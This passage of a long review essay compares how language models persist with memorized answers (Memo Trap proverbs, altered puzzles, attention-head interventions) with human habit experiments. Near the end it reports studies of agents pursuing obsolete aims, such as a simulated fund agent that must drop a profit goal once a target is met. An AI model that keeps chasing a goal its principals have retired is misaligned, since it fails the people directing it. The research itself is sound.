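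They also measured what share of the paragraphs in a response were closer in meaning to the original problem's solution than to the altered one's. Accuracy hardly fell until that share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In wrong answers from reasoning models, the share grew as the reasoning went on. Once a model has started on the old solution, the growing amount of its own text about that solution makes it more likely to continue.

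This suggests why reasoning can either reduce persistence or increase it. Suppose a model gives the familiar answer 30% of the time when it answers at once. When it reasons, it gives that answer 5% of the time if it works on the altered problem and 95% of the time if it reverts to the original. Persistence then falls to 14% if the model reverts in a tenth of its attempts, but rises to 50% if it reverts in half. With these made-up figures, reasoning reduces persistence only if the model reverts in fewer than about 28% of attempts.

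Some of the altered conditions look like mistakes. A person reading a breeding puzzle about permanently infertile rabbits might also suspect an error, and Jang and colleagues accept that this suspicion is not wrong in itself. They therefore tried adding three versions of a statement that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow its instructions. The best version raised the smaller Qwen3 model's score on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 43%, without lowering its score on the originals. Distrust of the prompt may therefore explain some of the errors, but most remained.

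### Stopping early or changing course

If long reasoning lowers accuracy on altered problems, shortening it might help. When Jang and colleagues made the smaller Qwen3 model answer after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 73% to 29% on the original ones. A fixed limit is therefore not a practical solution, since a user doesn't know in advance which problems the model will treat as familiar.

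A follow-up, *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026), tested three smaller reasoning models on a filtered version of the same problems. The method stopped a model's reasoning when its internal state changed suddenly and it was very confident of its next token. On the altered mathematics problems, this lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights from 48% to 33%. A smaller DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by about 3 points, and a Qwen3 model's accuracy did not change.

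These results do not necessarily conflict with the gain from a fixed limit. A confident model may already have settled on the old solution, and stopping it then prevents it from correcting the mistake. Lee and colleagues had more success letting the model continue and inserting a sentence, such as a statement that it was shifting its reasoning, at certain turning points. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points in both DeepSeek models and by 2 points in the Qwen3 model, though the Qwen3 gain could be due to chance.

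All of these models are at least a generation old, and long reasoning seems to have hurt only particular models. In the late-2026 test by Kelly and colleagues, more reasoning helped considerably on questions that require suppressing a natural answer.

### People who have to answer fast

People also fall back on trained responses when they have little time to think. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019), Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues taught participants to press one of four keys for each of four stimuli. According to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, one group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and another for about 40. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two stimuli, and participants learned the new arrangement before the test.

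In the test, participants had to respond in time with the last of four evenly spaced tones. The time between the stimulus and that tone varied, which controlled how long they had to prepare. When time was short, the group with four days of practice pressed the old keys more often than the other group. When they had more than about 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that the habit remains active even when behaviour looks goal-directed, and that it affects the response when the slower goal-directed one is not ready in time. Other researchers have replicated the main finding several times.

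A habit can also affect how long it takes to reach a correct answer. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which people with long training took longer than others to give the new response, even when they got it right. The equivalent in a reasoning model would be a longer chain of thought before a correct answer, and McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview tended to write more when the right answer was an improbable text.

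However, swapping the keys gives the participant a new correct response, much as Memo Trap names a new ending, rather than devaluing an outcome. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures after six days of nearly identical training, 1,440 trials in all. In one experiment, 29 people had to stop responding to stimuli whose outcome had lost its value. In the other, 28 people had to switch to a different response. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

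Time pressure brought out people's old responses when they had to switch to new ones, but not after outcome devaluation. Rafei and colleagues had noted beforehand that such a difference could arise simply because people have to withhold a response after devaluation but replace it when switching. The switching result is the human finding that most resembles quick answers from a language model.

The parallel with reasoning time is closest when reasoning is short. PaLM often gave the familiar ending when it had to answer directly and the requested ending when it could reason in writing first, and the models of late 2026 did better at high reasoning settings. But longer reasoning brought the old response back in the Qwen3 models, while extra time beyond 600 milliseconds did not do so in the experiment by Hardwick and colleagues.

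Tokens are also a poor equivalent of milliseconds. A language model runs its whole network even for a one-word answer, so switching off reasoning does not interrupt a calculation the way an early tone does. Hardwick's participants had also practised the new arrangement until they knew it, while the altered rule usually appears only once, in the model's prompt.

The strongest evidence for habit in the human experiment was that practice mattered only when people had little time to respond. None of the studies of language models varied both repetition and reasoning time. A researcher could do so by comparing common and rare sayings, with and without reasoning. If reasoning overrides habit in models as extra time does in people, common sayings should be much harder to change than rare ones when the model answers directly, and the difference should shrink or disappear when it reasons first.

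## What happens inside the model when the two answers compete?

Researchers can partly trace how a memorized answer competes with one from the prompt, because open models let them read and change the intermediate numbers the network computes. In several small base models, a few components pushed the output toward the memorized answer, and removing or reversing them often made the model give the prompt's answer instead. Such components are harder to find in some newer models, and their effects depend on the wording of the prompt.

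### Layers and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token of the prompt, the network keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each earlier token a weight, called the attention value, and combines the tokens' information in proportion to those weights. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, which processes each token's list separately and seems to hold much of what the model has memorized. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

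After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to what a single head has added, to measure how far that head raises "fonder" above "heavy". Apart from a rescaling, these contributions add up to h − g, the strength of the familiar answer minus the effect of the instruction. Researchers can also convert the whole list after each layer to see which word is ahead at that point. This technique, called the "logit lens", is less reliable in early layers.

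### How a memorized phrase takes the lead

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used the logit lens on 814 English idioms, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". They left out idioms of fewer than four words and those whose ending a model could guess from part of the phrase, so a model that supplies the last word of a remaining idiom has very probably memorized it. GPT-2 large completed 392 correctly.

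The model recalled those idioms in two phases. In the early layers, the correct word ranked about 3,000th among the candidates on average. By layer 20 of 36, it had risen almost to the top, but its probability was still below 0.1. The later layers raised that probability to more than 0.6. On ordinary Wikipedia text and on idioms the model got wrong, the two phases were much less distinct, and the probability of the predicted word ended at around 0.2.

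Haviv and colleagues then switched off most of the feed-forward contributions in up to three neighbouring layers of GPT-2 medium while it completed 100 memorized idioms. When those layers included the first, the model's answer changed on every idiom. The effect shrank quickly as the intervention moved up through the first ten layers. In the upper layers it rarely changed the word, though it lowered the model's confidence. The early layers therefore seem to retrieve the word, and the later ones seem to increase the model's confidence in it.

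If proverbs work the same way, "fonder" is already a leading candidate halfway through the network, and the instructed word, "heavy", has to overtake it in the remaining layers. Haviv and colleagues did not give the models contrary instructions, so this is an extrapolation.

### A remembered fact against a contrary statement

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick looked for the attention heads that influence the answer when a prompt states a false capital, such as London for Poland. They measured how strongly each of the 384 heads in the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights favoured Warsaw or London. One head in layer 15 consistently favoured the memorized capital, and another in layer 19 favoured the city in the prompt.

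They then multiplied the output of the memory head by −0.7. Across all 62,992 prompts, the share of answers that gave the prompt's city rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share that gave the real capital fell from 43% to 4%. Before the change, the capitals of countries that were common in the training text had been harder to override, but this difference disappeared. Strengthening the memory head had less effect, raising the share of real capitals only to 50%.

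A multiplier of −0.7 makes the head lower the model's preference for Warsaw instead of raising it, so the 86.2% overstates the effect of removing the head. The head also seems to deal with geography rather than memory in general, since the words it promotes most strongly are largely place names. On a broader set of facts, the same change made both the memorized answer and the prompt's answer less common.

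*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used more varied facts, in prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the prompt's answer (here, "Google") 96% of the time, and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights did so about 70% of the time. In GPT-2, the two answers competed mainly in the later layers, and attention heads influenced the outcome more than feed-forward blocks did.

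Two heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 accounted for about 70% of the support for the true answer. They took information from the word "Google" and lowered that word's score, rather than raising the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two attention values linking these heads to "Google" by five, the true answer's share rose from 4% to 50%. Changing three such values in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%.

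This complicates the comparison with habits. A head that suppresses a word copied from the prompt reduces g but leaves h unchanged. A model could therefore keep giving a familiar answer because it suppresses copying, even if more repetition in training had not strengthened that answer.

### Replications in newer models

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work of Ortu and colleagues and found a problem with its baseline. The test set was supposed to contain 10,000 facts that GPT-2 small completes correctly, but without the false statement the model ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of them. Many of the others could therefore show little competition between the two answers. The main findings held after the unsuitable prompts were removed.

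They also doubted that GPT-2 was following the instruction "Redefine". When they replaced it with "Fact Check", which should make a reader more suspicious of the statement, the share of true answers fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, and with "Review" it fell to 1.9%. GPT-2 small was apparently just completing a sentence that had already appeared in the prompt. When they changed the second sentence to a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the true answer's share rose to about 50% without any change to the heads.

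With the question format alone, the model gave 2,171 copied answers and 2,158 true ones. Changing the attention values as well cut the copied answers to 175 but raised the true answers only to 2,751. On about 1,400 prompts the model now gave some third word, so suppressing the copied answer did not always produce the true one.

In Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024 with 8 billion weights, the choice between the two answers appeared to depend less on a few attention heads. Turning off the head that most favoured the prompt's answer, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether more heads influence the choice in this model or the logit lens misses the important ones.

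Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to their 31 models, the largest of which has 32 billion weights. In every family, the real and false capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network. They also changed the false statement to "The capital of Poland is not London". This made little difference in the smallest Pythia model they tested, which has 160 million weights, but in the 12-billion-weight model it reduced the share of answers giving the false capital by 42 percentage points. The small model mostly copied from the prompt, while the large one took some account of what the sentence meant.

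The best layers for intervening may come before those where the answer becomes visible. *REAL* (2025) reports that steering a 32-layer Llama 3 model towards the prompt or towards its memory worked in layer 5 and in layers 11 to 16. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) locates conflicts between two memorized facts in the final layers, and reports that changing selected heads produced the intended answer in 84% of cases in Qwen3-4B and 99% in the older OPT-2.7B.

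The same attention head can favour the memorized answer with one prompt and the competing answer with another. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ranked the heads of Google's Gemma-2b by how strongly they favoured a false statement. When a longer, more persuasive passage replaced the statement, two of the top four heads favoured the memorized fact instead.

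They also showed mathematically how one head can do both jobs. In their simplified network, a head can take information from the subject of a fact, which leads to recall, or from a word in the prompt, which leads to copying. The network gives the memorized fact if

exp(A_fact) · R > exp(A_copy) · C

A_fact and A_copy are the head's attention scores for the two words, and R and C measure how strongly it turns each into an answer. Suppose A_fact is 1, R is 2, A_copy is 2 and C is 1. The left side is 5.4 and the right side is 7.4, so the network copies. If further training on the fact raised R to 3, the left side would be 8.2 and the network would give the fact instead. Repetition can therefore change the answer without making the head worse at copying, which is what the habit reading suggests.

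### Repetition within the prompt

A word can also become easier to process because it has already appeared in the prompt, an effect psychologists call repetition priming. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, measured it in 15 base and tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The models classified nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each of the 182 nouns appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between appearances, and the earlier answers stayed in the prompt.

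In all seven base models, the log-odds of the right answer rose by 5.0 to 6.9 from the first presentation to the fourth, and the number of words between presentations made no significant difference. Most tuned models improved less, and the benefit of repetition tended to shrink as that number grew. Two tuned models, Mistral's and the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, did worse on repeated words than on new ones.

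Ren and Wang then found the ten heads in each model whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted the improvement, and switched them off. For comparison, they switched off ten heads chosen at random.

| Model | Rise in log-odds, all heads on | Ten random heads off | Ten retrieval heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 6.89 | 6.12 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 5.52 | 5.21 | 1.84 |
| Llama 3, tuned | 2.05 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
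| Qwen2.5, tuned | 2.31 | 2.25 | 2.14 |

In the base Llama model, four presentations multiplied the odds of the right answer by almost 1,000 with all attention heads working, but by about 14 without the ten retrieval heads. The tuned models hardly changed.

Ren and Wang call the base models' behaviour automatic and the tuned models' behaviour controlled. But much of the base models' improvement may have come from copying an earlier answer. When dots replaced the earlier answers, the improvement in base models shrank to about 15% of its former size, and repetition now made results worse on average in all eight tuned models. The tuned models therefore depended more on the expected context around the word. Ren and Wang suggest that later training may have taught the tuned models to resolve conflicts, or just to avoid repeating themselves.

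The forty human volunteers fell in between. They took 648 milliseconds to classify a word the first time and 539 the fourth. Like the tuned models, they benefited less from repetition when the gap was longer, but repetition never slowed them down.

These findings concern words repeated within a prompt, not in training, so we can infer little from them about how strong a familiar answer is. They are more relevant to g. In Memo Trap, "heavy" is in the prompt and "fonder" is not, so attention heads that retrieve earlier words should make the instructed answer more likely. These heads may partly explain a base model's success, but they probably contribute less to a tuned model's success, if the result for classifying nouns also holds for completing proverbs.

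Tuning does not always shift a model towards the prompt. In experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, it made Qwen3 models give the memorized fact less often, by 13 percentage points on average, but instruction-tuned Ministral models gave it 21 points more often than their untuned versions. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text, whereas Ren and Wang used each tuned model's chat format, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

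### Strengthening the instruction from outside

Context-aware decoding, the method Shi and colleagues tried on Memo Trap, strengthens the effect of the instruction without touching any heads. The program runs the model once with the instruction and once without it, and amplifies the difference. In the log-odds of the familiar answer, that difference is −g, and the program adds it again with a weight a (the α of the earlier formula), which is 0 in ordinary writing:

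(h − g) + a × (−g) = h − (1 + a)g

For h = 2.94 and g = 2, the margin in ordinary writing is 0.94, and the model gives the familiar answer 72% of the time. With a = 1, the margin falls to 2.94 − 4 = −1.06, and the model gives the familiar answer 26% of the time.

The method can also distinguish models that look identical in an ordinary test. The three imaginary models used earlier to explain h and g all persist 72% of the time:

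| Imaginary model | h | g | Persistence at a = 0 | Persistence at a = 1 | Value of a that brings it to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0 | 72% | 72% | None |
| B | 2.94 | 2 | 72% | 26% | 0.47 |
| C | 6.91 | 5.96 | 72% | Under 1% | 0.16 |

The instruction has no effect in model A, so there is nothing to amplify. In model C, its effect is strong and falls just short of overcoming the memorized answer, so amplifying it slightly is enough to make the model follow the instruction.

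On the real Memo Trap items, setting a = 1 raised the base models' scores by 12 to 33 points, but they still missed around half. On the missed items, either g was less than half of h or the model wrote a third ending.

Later results are weaker. When Li and colleagues applied the method to Memo Trap proverbs, scores rose by 11 points for Gemma-2b, 9 for Llama 3 and 2 for Llama 2. Lee and colleagues gained an average of 3 points from a similar contrast, but their tuned models started from a much higher score.

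Context-aware decoding also treats any difference between the two runs as an effect of the instruction. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment in which putting an unrelated passage before a question made models disregard their learned answer in over 60% of cases. Some of g may therefore come from the presence of extra text, regardless of its content. Amplifying the difference also lowered the scores of the two instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 models by 1.5 and 3 points on ordinary questions with a reliable document. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) is an attempt to prevent such drops.

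### Removing memory heads on Memo Trap

Li and colleagues also changed attention heads while three base models completed Memo Trap proverbs. They compared their method, JuICE, with an earlier one, PH3, which uses 200 examples to find the heads that favour memorized answers and then removes them. The table shows how often each model wrote exactly the requested ending.

| Method | Gemma, 2 billion weights | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
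|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.5% | 26.6% | 24.5% |
| Extra prompting | 26.6% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| Context-aware decoding | 37.1% | 28.6% | 33.1% |
| Memory heads removed (PH3) | 57.8% | 68.7% | 48.5% |
| JuICE | 74.6% | 77.1% | 75.4% |

When PH3 used 200 examples, removing heads almost doubled Llama 3's score and more than doubled the scores of the other two models. With only four examples, removing heads still helped Gemma but did almost nothing for the Llama models, so the result depends heavily on which heads are chosen.

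JuICE needs only four examples to choose which attention heads to adjust, and some more to set how strongly to adjust them. It runs the model twice. The first run records the chosen heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them, some positive and some negative. Li and colleagues introduced the extra run because changing one head alters the input to later ones. In one test on facts, changing the three most useful heads raised the probability of the desired answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but changing ten raised it only to 0.14. A single-run version of JuICE scored at most 34.3% on the proverbs.

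The PH3 results are the best evidence here that the instruction affected the models but memory outweighed it. A model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so if the request for "heavy" had no effect, removing the heads that supported "fonder" should usually produce another natural ending, such as "stronger". Instead, the models wrote the requested word on a further 24% to 42% of the items. On those items, g was apparently above zero but smaller than h, as an excess of habit predicts. However, a tendency to repeat words from the prompt would also produce this result, because it too would increase support for "heavy" before any heads were removed.

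The higher JuICE scores are harder to interpret because the method can strengthen copying as well as weaken memory. It may create a preference for the requested word that the unaltered model did not have.

The items that stayed wrong might have a different cause. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) made Pythia models produce the same repeated passages from two kinds of prompt, and found that partly different attention heads produced the repetition. One head in the 1.4-billion-weight model supported the repetition after ordinary text but worked against it when the prompt had already shown the passage twice. Persistent errors that look the same could likewise have different mechanisms.

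Most of these interventions were on base models with at most 8 billion weights, and they examined the choice of a single word. Ortu and colleagues used only answers that fit in one token, and the logit lens results from Fouilhé and colleagues compare only the first token of each capital. When a reasoning model reverts to the solution of a famous puzzle, it does so over hundreds or thousands of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. Fouilhé and colleagues did include three reasoning models, but limited them to ten tokens, too few for a chain of thought.

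## Does a wrong answer show a habit or a misunderstood request?

A model that writes "fonder" when the prompt asks for "heavy" may have misunderstood the prompt or taken the request for a mistake, and neither is a habit. Psychologists face the same problem with people, because some apparent habits in the laboratory probably came from participants who still wanted the reward. Together, studies of language models control for all the main rival explanations, but few studies control for several at once. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would best separate a strong habit from weak control by the goal.

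### Rival explanations and their controls

| Rival explanation | Control | Studies with such a control |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not understand the request | Ask an easier question about the new rule, or make the same request where no familiar answer exists | Wu and colleagues; Thimmaiah and colleagues |
| It took the request for a mistake | State that the unusual wording is deliberate | Jang and colleagues |
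| The new task was too hard | Set an equally hard task with no familiar answer | O'Brien and colleagues; Thimmaiah and colleagues |
| The wording was ambiguous | Have people answer the same items | McKenzie and colleagues; Fascendini and colleagues |
| The scoring was misleading | Let the model write freely, and count how many wrong answers are the familiar one | Shi and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues |

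A simple way to test whether a model understands the request in Memo Trap is to repeat it with an opening that nobody has memorized, such as "Tuesdays make the librarian grow". If a model misses the requested ending on 30% of proverbs and 25% of invented openings, familiarity accounts for only about 5 of the 30 percentage points, and the rest comes from trouble with the request itself.

Some evidence suggests that the original prompts were unclear to the models. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, none of the prize tasks still showed inverse scaling in PaLM, and the trends became flat or U-shaped. But the example may also have shown the model that the usual answer was not wanted.

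The possibility of a misunderstood request matters most for Resisting Correction, where the model has to copy a sentence that contains an error. McKenzie and colleagues show GPT-4 correcting a misspelled word instead of repeating it. Most people who ask for a copy would be glad to have a typing error corrected, so GPT-4 may have treated the correction as part of the request. A prompt that calls the errors deliberate would test this. So would scoring the items by type, because some of them change a word in a famous quotation, which looks less like a typing error.

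In the tests by Gema and colleagues, three newer models copied the errors more faithfully when they reasoned for longer. That would be odd if the corrections came from careful thought about what the user wanted. But some of the models that Jang and colleagues tested concluded through reasoning that an unusual condition was a typo. Whether a wrong answer shows a habit or a misunderstood request may therefore depend on the model.

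Altered puzzles avoid the third problem when they are easier than the originals. Changed rules of arithmetic still have it, so it helps to compare swapped operators with meaningless letters.

The crowd workers who checked these prize tasks saw only a sample of the items, and they could look things up online. Even if they agreed perfectly on 50 items from a task, about 6% of its items could still be unclear. Their agreement also shows only that people understand the request.

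Scoring can mislead when a model has to choose between two fixed answers, neither of which it would have written. Schulz and Scheuber describe a two-option memory test that neuropsychologists use to detect people faking a poor memory. It is hard to score far below chance on such a test without knowing the right answers. A score far below chance on Memo Trap likewise shows that the model knows the proverb. It doesn't show that the model understood the request, because a model that ignored the instruction would get the same score.

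### Five attempts to train habits in people

Before 2018, only one published experiment had found that longer training makes people less sensitive to outcome devaluation. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, Sanne de Wit and colleagues report five attempts to produce this effect.

| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenters disconnected one of two shock devices |
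| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenters removed one of two earpieces |
| Press keys for coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per cue | Some coins now cost points |
| Press keys for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Press keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | The same |

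None of the five experiments showed that longer training leads to more persistence. In the shock experiment, people reduced their responses by 74% on average when the shock was no longer possible, and by 2% when it still was. The two training groups did not differ significantly. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, because people with 48 trials per cue adjusted less than people with 4. But people with 96 trials adjusted about as well as those with 4, when a habit that grows with practice should have made them adjust the least.

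De Wit and colleagues also checked whether people had understood the change by asking them, after the shock experiment, how confident they had been that the cue no longer meant a shock. The two groups averaged 86 and 83 out of 100, but the standard deviations were around 20, so some people must have had real doubts.

In the coin experiment, 6 of the 43 participants seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. They responded more for worthless coins than for valuable ones, or did not respond for valuable ones at all. A habit might make someone respond equally for both, but it would be unlikely to make them prefer the worthless coins. Leaving these six people out did not change the result.

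Participants in all five experiments still made some responses for devalued outcomes, most of all in the two experiments with snacks. De Wit and colleagues point out that this could reflect a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and that we cannot tell which from the behaviour alone. A language model's score on Memo Trap has the same limitation, because a large h and a small g lead to the same errors.

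The training may also have been too short. In one diary study they cite, people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit, ranging from 18 to 254.

### People who still wanted the reward

Two other groups repeated the snack experiment and again found that longer training made no difference. They suggested that one day of training was enough to give most people a habit, so two more days had no further effect. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected a simpler reason. People who have eaten too many snacks know they won't have to eat the ones they earn in the test, so they may keep pressing to take some home or because they are bored.

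They therefore used money. For either one or three days, 107 students pressed keys to earn diamonds and gold bars of equal value. The students then read that one of the two would now reduce their winnings. Before the test, they rated how pleasant they found each outcome, and on average rated the devalued one far lower.

Longer training again made no significant difference to how much people adjusted. A statistical method for finding groups separated 71 people who clearly adjusted from 36 who adjusted less. The second group included 24 of the 55 people with one day of training (44%) and 12 of the 52 with three days (23%), the opposite of what would be expected if longer training strengthened habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that people with more practice were less confused by the announcement.

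People in the group that adjusted less also rated the devalued outcome higher, as if they had missed or misunderstood the announcement. Across all participants, the rank correlation between the announcement's effect on ratings and the change in pressing was 0.32. In the data from the two snack studies, similar correlations were 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, so misunderstanding probably explains some of the apparent habits but leaves much of the variation unexplained. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

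They also found a scoring problem. Some people who never pressed for the devalued outcome were in the group that supposedly ignored its value, because they had pressed so little during training that their pressing could hardly fall. The opposite mistake is possible with small language models, which can look flexible only because they never learned the fact in question.

Another way to test for habits is contingency degradation, in which the reward keeps its value but the response stops being a good way to get it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, ran three such experiments with 50, 57 and 147 people. Over three days, participants practised one response about four times as much as another. During training, pressing a key earned a reward 60% of the time, and not pressing earned nothing. In the test,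 pressing still earned a reward 60% of the time, but not pressing now earned one 90% of the time. Each second counted as one opportunity, so over two minutes a person could expect 72 rewards from pressing every second and 108 from doing nothing.

During training, participants had pressed in about 90% of the seconds. In the test, they pressed in 36% to 63% of them, depending on the experiment, and the extra practice made no significant difference. Those who kept pressing tended to believe that pressing still brought the reward. Molinero and colleagues conclude that these people were pursuing a goal based on a mistaken belief.

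But the pressing could also have caused the belief. Someone who presses in nine seconds out of ten has only about 12 seconds in a two-minute block to discover that not pressing earns more. The ratings that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues collected are better evidence on this point, because participants gave them before the test began.

### Why averages are not enough

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend checking the devaluation for each person, since a large average change can hide a minority for whom it failed. The same applies to each item in a test of a language model. A model might pass a comprehension check on 90 of 100 items and give the familiar answer on 10. With these same averages, misunderstanding could explain every error if the model failed the check on those same 10 items, but would be a poor explanation for any of them if it passed the check on all 10.

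Distinguishing habit from misunderstanding becomes more important as models improve. GPT-4 got 61% of its base-9 sums wrong but passed 90% of the comprehension questions, so misunderstanding was unlikely to explain most of its errors. But if a model gets only 2% of altered items wrong and scores 98% on a comprehension check, misunderstanding could account for all of its errors.

Checking whether each item was understood is easier with a model than with a person. Asking people whether they have understood an instruction may remind them to follow it. A tester can give a model the check and the task in separate conversations, so that neither influences the other. The tester can also repeat both several times, which helps distinguish a misunderstanding from an occasional slip.

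### Schulz and Scheuber's design

A comprehension check can show that a model interpreted the request correctly, but not whether it failed because of a strong habit or weak control by the goal. In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed an experiment to separate these two explanations in an AI agent, a model that acts over several steps and receives the results. They are interested in compulsive behaviour in people, for which psychiatrists have proposed both explanations.

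Two identical copies of an agent learn to earn rewards by giving particular responses to particular cues, one training briefly and the other at length. The experimenter then makes one of the outcomes worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent about the change, and tests both copies without feedback. A further test measures whether the agent has learned which outcome each response earns. Finally, the experimenter silences the network pathway that links the cue directly to the response and checks whether the agent still responds for the worthless outcome.

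| Test | If the cause is excess habit | If the cause is weak goal-directed control |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and long training | The agent persists only after long training | It persists about equally after both |
| Knowledge of which outcome each response earns | Intact | Impaired |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome | It continues |

Nobody has run this experiment, and its predictions come from Schulz and Scheuber's own reading of the two theories.

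They give the most weight to silencing, and an experiment on helplessness in rats illustrates why. Animals that have received inescapable shocks often fail to escape later shocks, even when they can. They may have learned that nothing they do will help, as researchers thought for decades, but passivity may also be the natural response to long stress, which animals suppress once they learn that they have control.

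Both theories predicted the same behaviour, so more behavioural experiments did not settle the matter. Amat and colleagues then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they turned a wheel to end their shocks. The rats still learned to turn it, but the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This fits the second theory, in which that brain region suppresses passivity, and contradicts the first.

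Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on many descriptions of habits, so it might persist after long training because those texts describe such persistence. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore also test a "told copy", which is given an account of the training history but does not go through the training. If the told copy persists in the same way, the experiment cannot distinguish an effect of training from an effect of reading about it. If it does not persist, the result is informative only if the told copy can use such a description on some other task.

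They would also ask models from other developers to predict the results. They tried this on a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after reading a relaxation text. Three models from other companies correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader. GPT-4's answers therefore could not show whether it was in anything like an anxious state or was continuing the text in a predictable way. Of the 43 studies they reviewed, none that used a machine trained on text had used such a test to rule out predictable continuation.

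Other models may well predict the first two results in the table, since textbooks describe how habits grow with practice. The effect of silencing is harder to explain this way, because silencing changes the network but not the prompt. A told copy would be less useful for Memo Trap, where the supposed habit itself comes from text.

The main practical obstacle to silencing is that current networks rarely have a separate pathway to silence, because the same components take part in many kinds of behaviour. Researchers have done something similar by switching off attention heads that favour memorized proverbs, but those models had not learned the proverbs through reward. An experimenter would also have to show that silencing had not damaged the model in general, for example by testing unrelated abilities.

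The long-trained agent might also stop responding, as most people did in the experiments by de Wit and colleagues. There would then be no persistence to explain. The design would not show whether a habit came from a cached value or from repetition alone. Schulz and Scheuber left out the value-free theory because it predicts the same results as excess habit in all three tests.

In a related experiment on helplessness, Schulz used sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The result suggests that a history of rewards can change how a model learns afterwards, but the experiment did not test for habits and had no told copy.

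### A key that opens nothing

Most tests of familiar answers ask for a word, a number or a short solution. Two experiments with agents are closer to the rat's situation because the model has to act. In the first, from February 2026, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B moved one square at a time through a small maze towards a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that when a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs.

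In the maze without a door, about 97% of the model's moves were optimal, and 75% of the others went towards the key. The 75% is weaker evidence of an attraction to the key than it seems, because roughly half of all random moves would bring an agent closer to any given square, and because it covers only a small number of moves.

In another maze, the agent could take either of two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. It picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% in an otherwise identical maze without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 67% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent takes that route without the key, because it might prefer one route anyway.

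The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association. If so, the key prompts a habitual response, much as the opening words of a proverb do. But the prompt had explained what keys and doors were, so the agent may have thought the key could still matter. One could test this by asking a copy of the agent, in a separate conversation, whether the key had any use in that maze. Replacing the key with a stone would show whether the attraction has anything to do with keys.

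The agent may also have been wrong about where things were. In ordinary mazes without keys, the researchers trained a small classifier to reconstruct the agent's picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if that picture had been accurate. The classifier made many errors, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that many wrong moves came from an inaccurate picture of the maze. The researchers did not repeat this analysis in the mazes with a useless key, where it would have shown whether the agent had confused the key's square with the goal.

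### A goal that has served its purpose

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The fund's lasting goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it owned, but they prompted the agent to pursue profit first, until the fund met a set target. The agent then had to detect that the fund had met the target and return to reducing emissions. By that point, more than 95% of the portfolio was in shares chosen for profit.

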